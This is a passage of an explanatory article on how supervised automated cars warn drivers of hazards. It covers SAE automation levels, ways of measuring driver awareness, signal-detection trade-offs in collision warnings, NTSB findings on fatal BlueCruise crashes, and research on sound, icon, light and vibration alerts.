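# Hazard communication and driver awareness in supervised automated driving

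## What a supervising driver has to know

In supervised automated driving, a car steers and controls its speed while a human driver watches the road, remains responsible for the trip and steps in when the car makes a mistake. Carmakers use chimes, warning lights, seat vibrations and on-screen images of the surrounding traffic to draw the driver's attention to hazards. A hazard is a road user, object or condition that will lead to a conflict if neither the car nor the driver responds. No carmaker's warnings cover every hazard, so the driver has to learn much of what they know by looking through the windshield.

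### How Levels 2 and 3 divide the driving

Engineers and regulators describe driving automation on a scale from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full), which the engineering association SAE International publishes as standard J3016. The scale is based on the tasks that make up driving. iTeh Standards' *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, the 2021 text that SAE wrote with the International Organization for Standardization, lists these as steering; accelerating and braking; watching for objects and events and preparing a response; carrying out that response; planning maneuvers; and making the car noticeable with lights, horn and signals. It excludes choosing the destination and route.

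A Level 2 system, also called partial automation, steers and controls speed at the same time and on a sustained basis. It has to detect some of its surroundings to follow a lane or another car, but it cannot recognize or respond to every event, and the driver has to handle the rest. The number of events left to the driver varies from car to car. SAE J3016 classifies driving automation systems but sets no performance requirements, so one Level 2 car may brake for an object that another would hit.

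At Level 3 the system does all the driving within set conditions, such as a traffic jam on a freeway. The person in the driver's seat need not supervise, but must respond when the system asks for help, and the system has to keep driving for at least several seconds after asking. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018) says a Level 3 user needs only the kind of readiness that lets people notice a ringing fire alarm they weren't monitoring. Drivers using adaptive cruise control, a Level 1 feature that handles only speed, must instead monitor both the road and the cruise control and are "not to wait for an alert", and the same holds at Level 2.

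A car can warn only of hazards its sensors and software have detected, and a Level 2 driver is there partly to catch those they miss. A separate collision warning with its own triggers can catch some of the missed hazards, but not all. The current edition of SAE International's standard, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), excludes systems that inform, alert or warn the driver from its levels of automation because they do not change the driver's role.

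A takeover request is a message telling the driver to take control. SAE International reserves the term "request to intervene" for Level 3 and above. Cars below Level 3 also issue takeover requests, but the driver cannot count on having time to prepare. In one SAE example, a camera fault disables a Level 1 steering feature. The malfunction message appears as the feature switches off, and the driver must steer immediately. In another, a Level 3 car with a faulty radar slows down and keeps driving for several seconds while its user prepares to take over.

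In a silent failure, the automation misses or mishandles a hazard and gives no warning. "Failure" is broader here than in J3016, where a system failure means a malfunction. The iTeh Standards text excludes from that definition momentary lapses caused by the design limits of a Level 1 or 2 feature. In SAE's terms, a car is therefore working normally even if it heads straight for an obstacle it was not designed to handle.

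Level 3 would relieve drivers of most of this watching, but few can buy it. According to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), BMW is dropping its Level 3 system from this year's revised 7 Series, and Mercedes-Benz will probably do the same with the S-Class and EQS. The systems cost €6,000 to €7,000 and until recently worked only in good weather at up to 60 km/h on approved German motorways. Liability is also a factor, because the manufacturer bears it while a Level 3 system is driving, whereas the driver bears it at Level 2.

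### The systems in use

The largest Level 2 systems differ in where they work and in how their makers count users. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, works on city streets as well as highways. Tesla reported 1.74 million active users for the third quarter of 2026, up from 1.04 million a year earlier, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026). The figure includes monthly subscriptions and upfront purchases but not free trials, and it does not measure how often those people use the system.

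Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways, as long as a driver-facing camera detects that their eyes are on the road. The system was in 1.2 million vehicles in January 2026, as 森脇 reported in *フォード、新型EV向けハンズフリー運転システムを2027年導入へ…CES 2026* (2026). Their drivers had covered one billion hands-free miles by that fall, according to Dnistran in *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*.

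General Motors' Super Cruise, also a hands-free highway system, dates from 2017. Observer's *Mary Barra Pushes GM into A.I. and Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts its fleet at one million vehicles, but fleet size is a weak measure of use. According to Soha's *Góc trộm vía*, GM had reported just over 500,000 subscribers a year earlier, many of them on a free three-year trial, and about 40 percent of those whose trials ended that quarter chose to pay.

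Supervised automation is ordinary equipment on cars in China. 北京日报's *L2级组合驾驶辅助功能乘用车渗透率达70.5%* (2026) reports government figures showing that 70.5 percent of passenger cars in the first part of 2026 came with Level 2 functions, and 34.2 percent with navigate-on-autopilot, which follows a planned route and makes the lane changes and exits along it. Huawei's Qiankun ADS and BYD's God's Eye are two of the best-known product families. BYD had more than 2.3 million God's Eye cars in use by the end of November 2025, according to Soha's *Xe điện Trung Quốc bước vào cuộc đua 'thông minh hóa'*. Prices have fallen quickly. People's Daily Online's *Shift in intelligent EVs enthuses consumers* describes Huawei's plan to bring city-street assistance to cars costing around 150,000 yuan ($21,500), after such features were mostly limited to models above 300,000 yuan.

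### Situation awareness, and what it has to cover

Situation awareness is researchers' term for what a driver knows about the traffic around the car. Most of them use the definition by Mica Endsley, a human-factors researcher, who divided it into perceiving what is around, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. Each step depends on the one before. The model grew out of aviation, and it applies to anyone who has to watch a changing scene and act on it.

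A supervising driver has to watch the road and keep track of whether the automation is on, which mode it is in, what speed it is set to and what its limits are. The driver also needs some idea of which objects the automation has detected on the road and how it has classified them.

A driver traveling hands-free at 70 mph on an unlit highway at night may come upon a car stopped in the lane with its lights off. In two similar crashes in 2024, both fatal, Fords running BlueCruise hit stationary cars at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated them in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

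| What the driver tracks | Perceiving | Understanding | Projecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The road | A dark shape between the lane lines | It is a car, it is in this lane, and it is not moving | From 150 meters away, impact comes in under five seconds |
| The automation's state | The hands-free icon and a set speed of 70 mph | The car is steering and holding speed, and at this speed its cruise control does not slow for stationary vehicles | It will stay at 70 mph until the driver acts |
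| What the automation has detected | An empty lane on the screen, and no slowing | The software has missed the stopped car or classified it as something harmless | Neither braking nor a warning is likely |

The limit in the middle row comes from the Ford Mustang Mach-E. Ford designed the car's cruise control so that, above 65 mph, it does not slow for a vehicle that the sensors have never registered as moving. Below that speed it can slow for such a vehicle, but only if the sensors identify it as a hazard. A driver whose car has slowed for a stopped vehicle at 50 mph could reasonably but wrongly expect it to do the same at 70 mph. According to the NTSB, Ford included general warnings about the cruise control's limits in the manual but did not mention this one.

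The automation has more states than on and off. BlueCruise has a hands-free mode and a hands-required mode, each with its own icon, and the car switches from hands-free to hands-required automatically if the driver accelerates past 80 mph. Drivers can also turn off automatic emergency braking and still use BlueCruise, so two identical cars showing the same icon may differ in whether emergency braking is available.

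Even when a stopped car appears on the screen, the driver cannot assume that the system will brake for it, because Ford's restriction applies to stationary vehicles that the sensors have detected.

A supervising driver needs to know whether the car will respond to a hazard, as well as that the hazard is there. In an emergency, a driver who sees a stopped car should brake, whatever the automation is doing. But a driver who braked for everything that might need braking would get little use from the system and would annoy the traffic behind, so in practice people wait to see whether the car reacts. At 70 mph, the car covers about 31 meters during every second of waiting. If the driver first makes out the stopped car at 150 meters, the time to collision (distance divided by closing speed) is 4.8 seconds. Hard braking at 7 meters per second squared takes about 70 meters, which leaves 2.6 seconds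 for the driver to react and apply the brakes. Unless the driver already knows that the car will not slow, waiting to find out may use up most of that time.

### How researchers measure awareness

Researchers cannot observe awareness directly, so they infer it from answers, ratings, eye movements or actions. The measure they choose affects what a study can show.

Endsley's own method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The researcher freezes a driving simulation without warning, blanks the screens and asks the driver where the nearest vehicle is, whether it is moving and what will happen in the next few seconds. The researcher then checks the answers against the simulator's record. SAGAT thus tests knowledge rather than opinion, and it can identify a driver who saw the dark shape but took it for a moving car. However, it interrupts the task, relies on memory and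 cannot be used in real traffic. The questions can also alert participants to what they should watch for in the next run. The test covers only what the researcher thought to ask, so questions about traffic will not show that a driver misunderstood the cruise control's limits.

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) asks people to rate themselves after a trial. The ratings fall into three groups: the demand the situation placed on attention, the supply of attention the person had to give, and how well the person understood what was going on. The usual overall score is understanding minus the difference between demand and supply:

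SA = Understanding − (Demand − Supply)

SART is quick and doesn't interrupt the task, but people cannot report what they failed to notice. A driver who never saw the stopped car may remember an easy, well-understood drive and give it a high score. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, cite a direct comparison in which SAGAT measured the accuracy of people's knowledge, while SART tracked their confidence more closely. They also cite a study of control-room operators whose demand and supply ratings grouped with ratings of mental workload, leaving only understanding as a separate factor. The overall SART score can therefore change just because the task felt easier.

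Wang and colleagues had eighteen people monitor simulated self-driving cars and drones while up to three other vehicles closed in at 15 meters per second. Participants had camera views, a vibrating vest that signaled where the hazards were, or both. Awareness was scored with SART, a self-rating questionnaire, because the trials were too short to pause for questions. Scores were higher with the vest than with the camera views alone, with no increase in workload, even when the screens were off. The vest may well have made the hazards easier to locate. But people facing blank screens knew nothing about the traffic beyond what the vest signaled, and they still rated their awareness higher than when they could see the road. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the increase reflects better knowledge rather than greater confidence.

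Eye tracking works on real roads and does not rely on drivers' own reports. It records where drivers looked, when and for how long, so it can show that a driver never looked toward the stopped car, but not whether a driver who did look noticed the car or realized it was standing still. There is also no agreed amount of looking that counts as monitoring. SAE International notes that drivers normally check the road between short glances elsewhere and need not watch it continuously.

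The last option is to measure what drivers do, such as how soon they brake or whether they steer away from the hazard. These measures bear most directly on safety, but they are available only when something happens, and they do not show why a driver responded late. Suppose two drivers both brake a second too late for the stopped car. One had not seen it, and the other saw it early but was waiting for the automation to slow down. A more conspicuous warning about the road might have helped the first driver, while the second needed to know what the automation was going to do. Response time alone cannot distinguish the two cases, and a researcher who infers poor awareness from late braking and then uses poor awareness to explain the late braking is reasoning in a circle.

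## How the car decides when to warn

A collision warning depends on a chain of estimates, and an error in any of them can cause a false alarm or a missed obstacle. Without better sensors or software, designers can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. Because real hazards are rare, even very accurate software will give mostly false alarms unless designers set it to withhold warnings in doubtful cases.

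### From sensor data to alert

A car approaching a stopped vehicle in its lane on a highway at night first has to detect it. Radar sends out radio waves and measures the distance and closing speed of whatever reflects them. Software searches camera images for vehicles, people and lane lines. Many cars then combine the two sources, a technique called sensor fusion. Radar is good at picking out moving vehicles because their speed differs from that of the scenery. But a stopped vehicle closes at the same speed as the signs, barriers and bridges around it, so radar cannot use speed to tell them apart.

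Next, the software classifies the object. A car, a metal sign and a bridge support can all return strong radar echoes, so the software also needs the camera to tell them apart. The class also affects what the car does. The collision warning in Ford's 2022 Mustang Mach-E works for vehicles at any speed the car can reach, but for pedestrians and cyclists only up to 50 mph, according to the owner's manual.

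The software must then predict whether the object lies in the car's path. At 150 meters, a lane 3.6 meters wide spans 1.4 degrees of the view ahead. If the road curves with a radius of 1,000 meters, the lane at that distance is 11 meters to the side of straight ahead. A small error in angle or curvature can make the software place a car in the lane when it is on the shoulder, or on the shoulder when it is in the lane. Data recorded in one of the two fatal BlueCruise crashes may show such an error. The Ford calculated a time to collision for a moving car that was 4.7 meters to its right, in the next lane. The NTSB suggested that the curve of the road or the method of calculation could explain this.

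The car next estimates time to collision. Dividing distance by closing speed assumes both vehicles hold their speed, so it overestimates the time when the car ahead is braking. Some algorithms therefore also estimate the other car's deceleration. Others use time headway, the time the car would take to cover the gap at its current speed. For a stationary obstacle, time headway is the same as distance divided by closing speed.

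Finally, the software sounds the alert only if its confidence that the threat is real reaches a threshold. One car can have several thresholds. On the Mach-E, a forward collision warning requires less confidence than automatic emergency braking, which needs high confidence from radar and camera together. Radar alone can set off the warning if the object is moving.

### Why most alarms are false

Signal detection theory, developed in the 1950s, describes the choice of warning threshold. Each event the software assesses has one of four outcomes. A hazard with a warning is a hit, and a hazard without one is a miss. A warning without a hazard is a false alarm. Silence when there is no hazard is a correct rejection, which the driver never notices.

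Suppose the software gives every event a danger score. Most harmless events score low and most hazards score high, but the two groups overlap. A sign just beyond the crest of a hill may score higher than a dark car with its lights off. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations. Better sensors and software increase it. Lowering the threshold turns some misses into hits, but it also turns some correct rejections into false alarms. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, then

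d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the bell curve. A system with 99 percent hits and 1 percent false alarms has a d′ of about 4.65.

That sounds excellent. But suppose that only one event in 10,000 is a hazard. A million events then include 100 hazards, and the system warns of 99 of them. It also sounds for 1 percent of the 999,900 harmless events, which makes 9,999 false alarms. Of 10,098 warnings, 99 are right, or about 1 percent. In general, if p is the share of events that are hazards, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate,

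share of warnings that are right = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

Because real hazards are so rare (p is small), the false-alarm rate F affects the share of warnings that are correct far more than the hit rate H does. Raising H from 99 to 100 percent adds one correct warning per million events. Cutting F from 1 to 0.01 percent removes about 9,900 false warnings per million events, and about half of the remaining warnings are then correct.

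With better sensors, a designer could cut the false-alarm rate to 0.01 percent and keep the same hit rate. With the old sensors, the designer could reach that rate by raising the warning threshold, but the system would miss about 18 hazards in every 100.

| Per million events, 100 of them hazards | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 99 | 1 | 9,999 | 1% |
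| Better sensors | 99 | 1 | 100 | 50% |
| Original sensors, higher threshold | 82 | 18 | 100 | 45% |

Warnings on real roads are right more than 1 percent of the time, at least if "right" is defined generously. Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, cite a field test in which 66 drivers covered 49,000 miles with a collision warning switched on. They got about one warning and 0.45 false alarms per 100 miles. Kass, in *Unnecessary alarms*, estimates from recordings of ordinary driving that about half of forward collision alarms are unnecessary. In those cases the algorithm worked correctly, but the drivers responded little or not at all.

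The share of warnings that correspond to a real hazard is much lower if only near-collisions count as hazards. Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, cite driving data in which few warnings came before a near-collision. Both findings can be true because a warning can be reasonable but unneeded. For example, a driver may get one when closing quickly on a car that is about to turn off the road.

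In most safety-critical workplaces, designers set alarm thresholds low to miss as little as possible, and most of the alarms are false, according to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*. Some carmakers let the driver make part of this choice. Polestar 2 drivers who find the warnings too frequent can reduce the "sensitivity", which controls the distance at which warnings start, according to the manual page *Select sensitivity for assistance at risk of collision*. In signal detection terms, this setting moves the threshold but doesn't change the car's ability to tell hazards from harmless objects.

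### How early a warning has to come

The Ford in the BlueCruise crash in San Antonio was traveling at 74.7 mph, or 33.4 meters per second. Suppose a driver at that speed reacts to a warning in 1.5 seconds and then brakes hard, at 7 meters per second squared. The car covers 50 meters before the brakes come on and another 80 meters while slowing to a stop, about 130 meters in all. At 33.4 meters per second, an obstacle 130 meters away is 3.9 seconds away, so the warning has to come at least that early. For a stationary obstacle,

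minimum warning time = reaction time + speed / (2 × deceleration)

At 45 mph the same driver needs only 2.9 seconds and 59 meters.

Reaction time depends on what the driver was doing before the warning. The NTSB cites a simulator experiment by Horrey and Wickens in which a hazard appeared only after drivers had looked up from a task inside the car, leaving about 2.5 seconds before a collision. When they had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds, they took 1.5 seconds on average to respond and had no collisions. When they had looked away for more than 1.6 seconds, they took 2 seconds and collided more often. At the San Antonio speed, a 2-second reaction raises the minimum warning time to 4.4 seconds and the distance to 146 meters. The participants were driving manually, and people supervising automation may need longer to react.

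Because automatic braking does not have to wait for the driver to react, it could start 2.4 seconds before impact, under the same assumptions, and still stop the car. This gives the software another second and a half to confirm what it has detected. A warning early enough for the driver to act on has to rely on a longer prediction and weaker evidence. Four seconds before a predicted impact, a pedestrian may still stop at the curb, or the car in front may change lanes.

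A collision warning system may give many false alarms and still warn too late. *Augmented Driver Behavior Models for High-Fidelity Simulation Study of Crash Detection Algorithms* (2022) compared forward collision warning algorithms in simulated traffic, with drivers who took 1.3 seconds to react. For an aggressive driver, the "early" and "intermediate" versions of an algorithm from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, gave the most warnings, and most of those were false. Warnings still came too late for the driver to avoid the collision effectively. False alarms also created a risk, because a driver who braked hard in response to one could force the cars behind to brake hard too.

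### Ford's 65 mph rule

Under Ford's rule, when the Mach-E is traveling above 65 mph, its cruise control does not slow for stationary vehicles. In effect, this sets the threshold for responding so high that no stationary vehicle can meet it, which eliminates both false alarms and correct responses. The rule does not apply to a car that brakes to a halt while the radar is tracking it.

Ford told the NTSB it was worried about false alarms. The sensors might mistake a sign, an overpass or a bridge abutment for a stopped vehicle, and the car would then slow suddenly in fast traffic for no reason visible to the drivers behind. At higher speeds the car has to select its target from farther away, which makes it more likely to select the wrong one. Ford said it believed its approach to this risk was consistent with the rest of the industry's.

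Ford's concern is reasonable, because a car on a highway passes far more signs and bridges than stopped vehicles, and unneeded braking is more dangerous than an unneeded chime. But braking distance rises with the square of speed, so the rule stops the cruise control from helping at the speeds where a late response does the most harm. Drivers could compensate if they knew about the rule, but the owner's manual does not mention it.

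The rule applies only to cruise control. Forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking are separate systems that, according to the manual, can detect stationary vehicles up to the car's top speed, though they perform less well at night. But Ford representatives told investigators that they would not expect the current generation of radar-and-camera systems to detect a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to brake for it at high speed in the dark. The NTSB called the information in the manual "somewhat conflicting" and found it unclear whether anyone should have expected the two systems to act in time.

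Data from the BlueCruise crash in Philadelphia illustrate the thresholds for warning and braking. The Ford was traveling at about 72 mph toward a stopped Hyundai Elantra. Its fusion software registered the Elantra as a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact, from about 15 meters away. The camera had found no threat, so the detection probably came from radar alone. The software's confidence was too low to request emergency braking but high enough for a collision warning, which the system requested in the last 0.2 seconds. The car did not record whether the warning reached the driver, who in any case would have needed nearly four seconds to stop.

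A lower braking threshold might have reduced the impact speed slightly, but it could not have prevented this crash unless the car had detected some trace of the Elantra earlier. It is unknown whether it had, because the recorder stored data only on the vehicle that the software treated as the lead. The NTSB concluded that the combination of a stationary vehicle, highway speed and darkness was probably beyond what either system could handle. The standard safety tests of the time could not have revealed this, because none of the three testing programs the NTSB reviewed used a speed above 50 mph for a stopped car ahead.

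### What false alarms and misses do to drivers

Researchers distinguish compliance (acting when an alarm sounds) from reliance (carrying on without checking while it is silent). If the two were independent, false alarms would weaken only compliance, and missed hazards would weaken only reliance.

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested 32 students, who used a joystick to keep a drifting target centered while they watched a hard-to-read gauge for failures. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. In the other two groups, the alarm was wrong on 32 of 80 trials. All the errors were false alarms in one group and misses in the other, and the participants knew which kind to expect.

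People in the false-alarm group reported a failure after only 35 percent of the false alarms, so they were checking the gauge for themselves. They were still worse at detecting failures (d′ of 2.04) than the miss group (2.61) and people with no alarm (3.03). They also did worse at the joystick task than people with a perfect alarm, even while the alarm was silent. Silence always meant that nothing was wrong, yet they kept checking. False alarms weakened both compliance and reliance, whereas misses appeared to weaken only reliance.

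The cause of a false alarm matters too. Lees and Lee had 64 people drive a simulator for about 27 minutes through 12 harmless events and five dangerous ones. One group got no warnings, and another got warnings only for the dangerous events. A third group also got a warning at each harmless event, such as a parked car straightening up in its space. The fourth group got the same number of extra warnings, but at seemingly random moments. In each of the last two groups, 29 percent of the warnings were right.

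Drivers braked for 82 percent of the warnings that came with a visible event and for 35 percent of the random ones. This is partly because the visible events gave them something to brake for, but they also braked more often than drivers who met the same events without a warning. In most of the real dangers, drivers who had received understandable warnings braked more often than any other group, including those whose system had never been wrong. Drivers who had received random warnings slowed down less and swerved more. They rated their trust in the system at 2.5 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for understandable warnings and 3.3 for accurate ones.

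A warning system that gave random false alarms was still useful. Among drivers busy with a touchscreen task, those with any of the three warning systems released the accelerator sooner than those with none. In the final event, when a parked car suddenly pulled out, the type of system made no significant difference.

An early false alarm may do more harm than a later one, though perhaps not for long. In *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* (Weibull, Norell and colleagues, 2026), 80 simulator drivers each received three alerts that an emergency vehicle was approaching from behind, one of them false. Drivers whose first alert was false delayed the emergency vehicle by 8.45 seconds at the next alert, which was true. Those whose first alert was true delayed it by 1.58 seconds. By the third alert, when both groups had received one true and one false alert, the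 delays were similar, at 3.95 and 3.6 seconds. These alerts came about 18 seconds ahead, which gave drivers time to check the mirror, but a driver with four seconds to stop would not have that time.

Song and Wolfe studied the timing of warnings and the effect of false alarms in two separate experiments with dashcam clips. In the first, every clip contained a hazard, and 46 young drivers had to identify which side it was on. A beep half a second before the hazard began made them about 400 milliseconds faster than no beep. Even a beep 100 milliseconds after it began helped. In the second experiment, only half the clips contained a hazard, and beeps also sounded during harmless clips. The 48 participants got no measurable benefit from the beeps, whether the beeps matched the clip 80 percent of the time or 50 percent. However, the participants already spotted most hazards, which left little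 room to improve, and they were not controlling a car.

Hazards are also much more common in laboratory tests than on real roads, and this affects people as well as software. The NTSB cites experiments in which people could spot a sudden hazard from less than half a second of video when half the clips contained one. When only 1 percent of clips did, they missed 57 percent of obvious hazards.

A system that misses hazards can make drivers more watchful. In *The car that cried wolf* (2019), Ernestine Fu and colleagues put drivers in a full-vehicle simulator with automatic emergency braking. Over nine encounters, the system worked perfectly for one group, gave false alarms to another and missed hazards that were not life-threatening for a third. Then it failed to detect a pedestrian in the road. Drivers in the third group, who had learned to expect misses, were better at avoiding the pedestrian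 than those in the other two.

In *Is Too Much System Caution Counterproductive?*, Fu and colleagues (2020) tested 48 drivers and found the same advantage for a miss-prone system. Drivers also did worse as the car took over more of the driving. The researchers called the car Level 3, but drivers had to monitor it for failures, so the task was close to supervising a Level 2 system. Both experiments tested drivers at a moment when the braking failed. They do not show how many crashes a more sensitive system would have prevented when its braking worked, so they are weak grounds for designing a car to miss more hazards.

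*Silence Is Not Assurance* (2026) examined how drivers of production cars from Toyota, Hyundai and Honda behaved when the lane-keeping system reported that it had detected the lane but its own confidence was low. Drivers steered forcefully within three seconds in 27 percent of these cases, compared with 6 percent when the system reported the lane with high confidence. The difference disappeared once the analysis accounted for how much turning the road required, so the drivers were responding to the road rather than to a problem that the status report concealed.

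### Graded alarms

A graded alarm has more than one level, such as a soft amber signal for a possible hazard and a loud red one for a probable hazard. The amber signal gives the driver time to prepare, and the red one stays rare enough for the driver to believe it.

Jones tested this idea in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids* by giving drivers one of three versions of a forward collision warning and putting them in situations that would end in a collision unless they responded. Drivers whose warnings came in stages and indicated the direction of the hazard avoided danger more effectively than drivers without early alerts. The direction cue might have helped on its own, so this comparison does not show how much the stages contributed.

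Results from other fields are mixed. In laboratory tasks, people have often done better with three-level alarms than with a single low-threshold alarm, because they could treat likely and unlikely alerts differently. But in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) found that three levels worked no better than two when pilots used alerts about nearby aircraft. They also found that pilots complied less as false alerts became more common.

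Grading sorts the alarms but adds no new evidence about the hazard, and because hazards are rare, the lower level is very unreliable. Suppose the original system in the table had both thresholds, with red at the higher one and amber at the lower. Per million events, it would give about 182 red alerts, of which 45 percent would be right, and about 9,900 amber alerts, of which about 17, or about one in 600, would be right. Drivers would have good reason to ignore amber, and those who did not might be watching a harmless object when a real hazard appeared elsewhere.

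Lees and Lee's results suggest that drivers would accept an amber alert more readily if they could see what had caused it. Their drivers accepted a system that was wrong 71 percent of the time when each unneeded warning came with a visible event. But the experiment did not test a rate as low as one correct alert in 600, and the drive lasted less than half an hour. Some designers have replaced alert levels with displays that show the car's uncertainty continuously.

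## The forms that hazard messages take

Once a threat crosses the software's warning threshold, the message must reach a driver who may be looking at the road, a phone or the scenery. A message can convey that something is wrong, where it is, what it is and what to do about it. Few messages convey all four, and those that do take longer to understand, which matters when a driver has four seconds to stop.

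| Channel | A possible message about a car stopped in the lane ahead | What the driver still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Icon behind the steering wheel | A picture of a car with the word "Brake" | Where the car is and how far away |
| Chime | Three fast beeps | Everything except that something is wrong |
| Speech | "Stopped car ahead" | How far away it is, and whether to brake or steer |
| Seat vibration | Two pulses at the front of the seat | What the hazard is |
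| Light at the edge of the windshield | A red glow along the bottom of the glass | What the hazard is |
| Head-up overlay | A red frame around the car itself | Whether to brake or steer |

### What each channel can convey

An icon can show a lot of detail, and it stays on the screen until the driver has time to read it. But drivers easily overlook icons when the road is busy, and a detailed display can itself distract them, according to the research that van den Beukel, van der Voort and Eger (2016) review in *Supporting the changing driver's task*. Icons are also a poor way to reach a driver who is texting. *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* notes that visual takeover requests work less well when the driver's other activity also uses the eyes.

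Sounds reach drivers wherever they are looking, so designers favor them for urgent warnings. A plain chime conveys only that something is wrong, and it competes with the radio and the navigation system. Faster and higher-pitched sounds seem more urgent but also more annoying. Chu, Lo and Huang (2026) point out in *Multimodal Takeover Requests for Drivers with Hearing Loss* that some drivers turn off annoying alarms and others cannot hear them reliably.

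Speech can name the hazard or tell the driver what to do, but it takes time. At an ordinary speaking rate, "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead" takes more than two seconds to say, and a car at 70 mph travels over 60 meters in that time. A single loud word is quicker but may backfire. Van den Beukel and his coauthors cite a simulator experiment in which most drivers who heard "Danger" at 85 decibels crashed, as did most of those who got no warning. The loud warning was suspected of startling the drivers who heard it.

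Vibration in the seat or steering wheel also reaches a driver who is looking elsewhere, and it can easily indicate left or right. But it can carry only a few distinct meanings, and it is a poor way to give routine information because people feel it as urgent. Other devices apply force to the controls. *Buzz Buzz* (Pandey, 2021) cites a study in which forces on the gas pedal signaled the distance to the car ahead. Drivers who felt the forces kept the same distance as drivers who did not, and in critical situations they finished tasks such as choosing a CD track sooner. Forces on the steering wheel have helped people steer through curves, although they may also encourage speeding. A driver traveling hands-free would not feel the forces on either control.

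Light strips along the windshield or its pillars appear at the edge of the driver's vision. The light's position shows where to look and its color shows how urgent the hazard is, but the light cannot show what the hazard is. In *Human-Vehicle Interaction to Support Driver's Situation Awareness in Automated Vehicles*, Capallera, Angelini and colleagues sort displays by how much attention they need. The most demanding displays leave a person unable to do anything else important at the same time. Peripheral displays need less attention, so a driver can take them in while doing something else. Most of the 37 papers in their review, which covers cars at Level 3 and above, describe displays that use only one channel.

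A head-up overlay can mark the hazard itself, so the driver does not have to look down at a screen and then find the matching object on the road. *In-vehicle Displays to Support Driver Anticipation of Traffic Conflicts in Automated Vehicles* (He, Kanaan and Donmez) cites two studies in which overlays helped drivers respond sooner when the automation failed. But van den Beukel's team left overlays out of its 2016 experiment because the projectors then available covered too narrow an angle to mark hazards at the sides. Overlays can also show what the car has detected and what it plans to do.

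### Fast reactions and good ones

Drivers generally respond soonest to messages that use several channels at once. Pandey describes two studies that compared visual, audible and vibrating takeover requests, alone and in combination. Visual requests alone did worst in both studies, and the combination of all three did best in one. In a third study, people found warnings more urgent and somewhat more annoying as the number of channels rose.

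Chu and colleagues compared plain takeover requests with ones that carried more information. Forty people rode in a simulated Level 3 car at 60 mph while doing a visual puzzle. Six times per drive, a construction zone blocked their lane, and they had to take over and move left or right without hitting the cars coming up on either side. The request came through a screen, through vibrations in the seat, or through both. In one drive, the request was a plain alert, such as a red circle. In another, it showed which side a car was approaching from, and in a third, it pointed toward the safer lane. Half the participants wore earplugs and headphones playing white noise to simulate hearing loss, which made no significant difference.

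Drivers reacted fastest to every kind of message when it came through both the screen and the seat. They reacted faster to plain alerts than to the other two kinds of message, but plain alerts sent through both channels also led to the most abrupt maneuvers. Takeovers were smoothest after messages about where the other car was.

The way the researchers measured reactions favored the plain alert. They had told participants to brake first, to switch off the automation, and then to steer, and they measured reaction time up to the first movement of the brake or wheel. A driver could therefore react quickly without knowing which lane was free. Other research suggests that a fast reaction is not always a safe one. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites a study in which drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' warning but most safely with seven.

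### Sounds, icons and lights in a supervised car

Van den Beukel and colleagues compared whole interfaces under partial automation. Their 37 participants rode in a simulated car with a traffic-jam system that steered and followed the car ahead at up to 50 km/h. They could read the news or pick music on a tablet when they judged it safe. Each person tried three interfaces:

- **Sound:** a beep meant "pay attention" and a harsh rattle meant "take over".
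- **Icon:** the same sounds, plus a picture behind the steering wheel showing the system's status and the warning.
- **Light:** the same sounds, plus lights around the windshield and side windows, yellow for attention and red for takeover. The seat also vibrated when the driver had to take over.

Where two highways merged, the car gave a visual alert without sound or vibration. Drivers noticed the light in 19 of 23 cases and the icon in 9 of 22. To measure whether drivers also knew about the merging traffic, the researchers used SAGAT, a method that freezes the drive and questions the driver. Near a busy on- and off-ramp, drivers with the light perceived more of what mattered than drivers with the icon. This evidence is weaker, because the difference across all three interfaces was not statistically significant.

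The light interface did not help in emergencies. When the car ahead braked hard or another car cut in, drivers crashed in 10 of 49 cases with light, 7 of 48 with sound alone and 6 of 47 with the icon. These differences could easily be due to chance, but the researchers had expected the light and vibration to do best. Seventeen participants said the light interface got their attention but was "too much", and participants reported a fright five times. The researchers suspected that sound, light and vibration together had startled people or made the situation seem more dangerous than it was.

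Drivers also had trouble when the car ahead left the lane and the system, with nothing to follow, requested a takeover. They succeeded in 34 of 68 cases. The success rate was 39 percent with sound alone and about 55 percent with each of the other signals. Drivers who responded took an average of 4.3 seconds to press the accelerator with sound alone, 4.9 with the icon and 5.3 with the light. The extra information may have helped more people understand the request while slowing them down, but the differences in success rate and response time were not statistically significant, and none of the drivers had learned the signals beforehand.

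Of 34 people, 19 preferred the light and 24 rated sound alone the worst. The researchers concluded that drivers need different interface features for supervising than for intervening. A light that shows drivers where to look is useful while they still have time to look, but less useful when they must brake immediately to avoid a collision.

### Vibrations that describe the road

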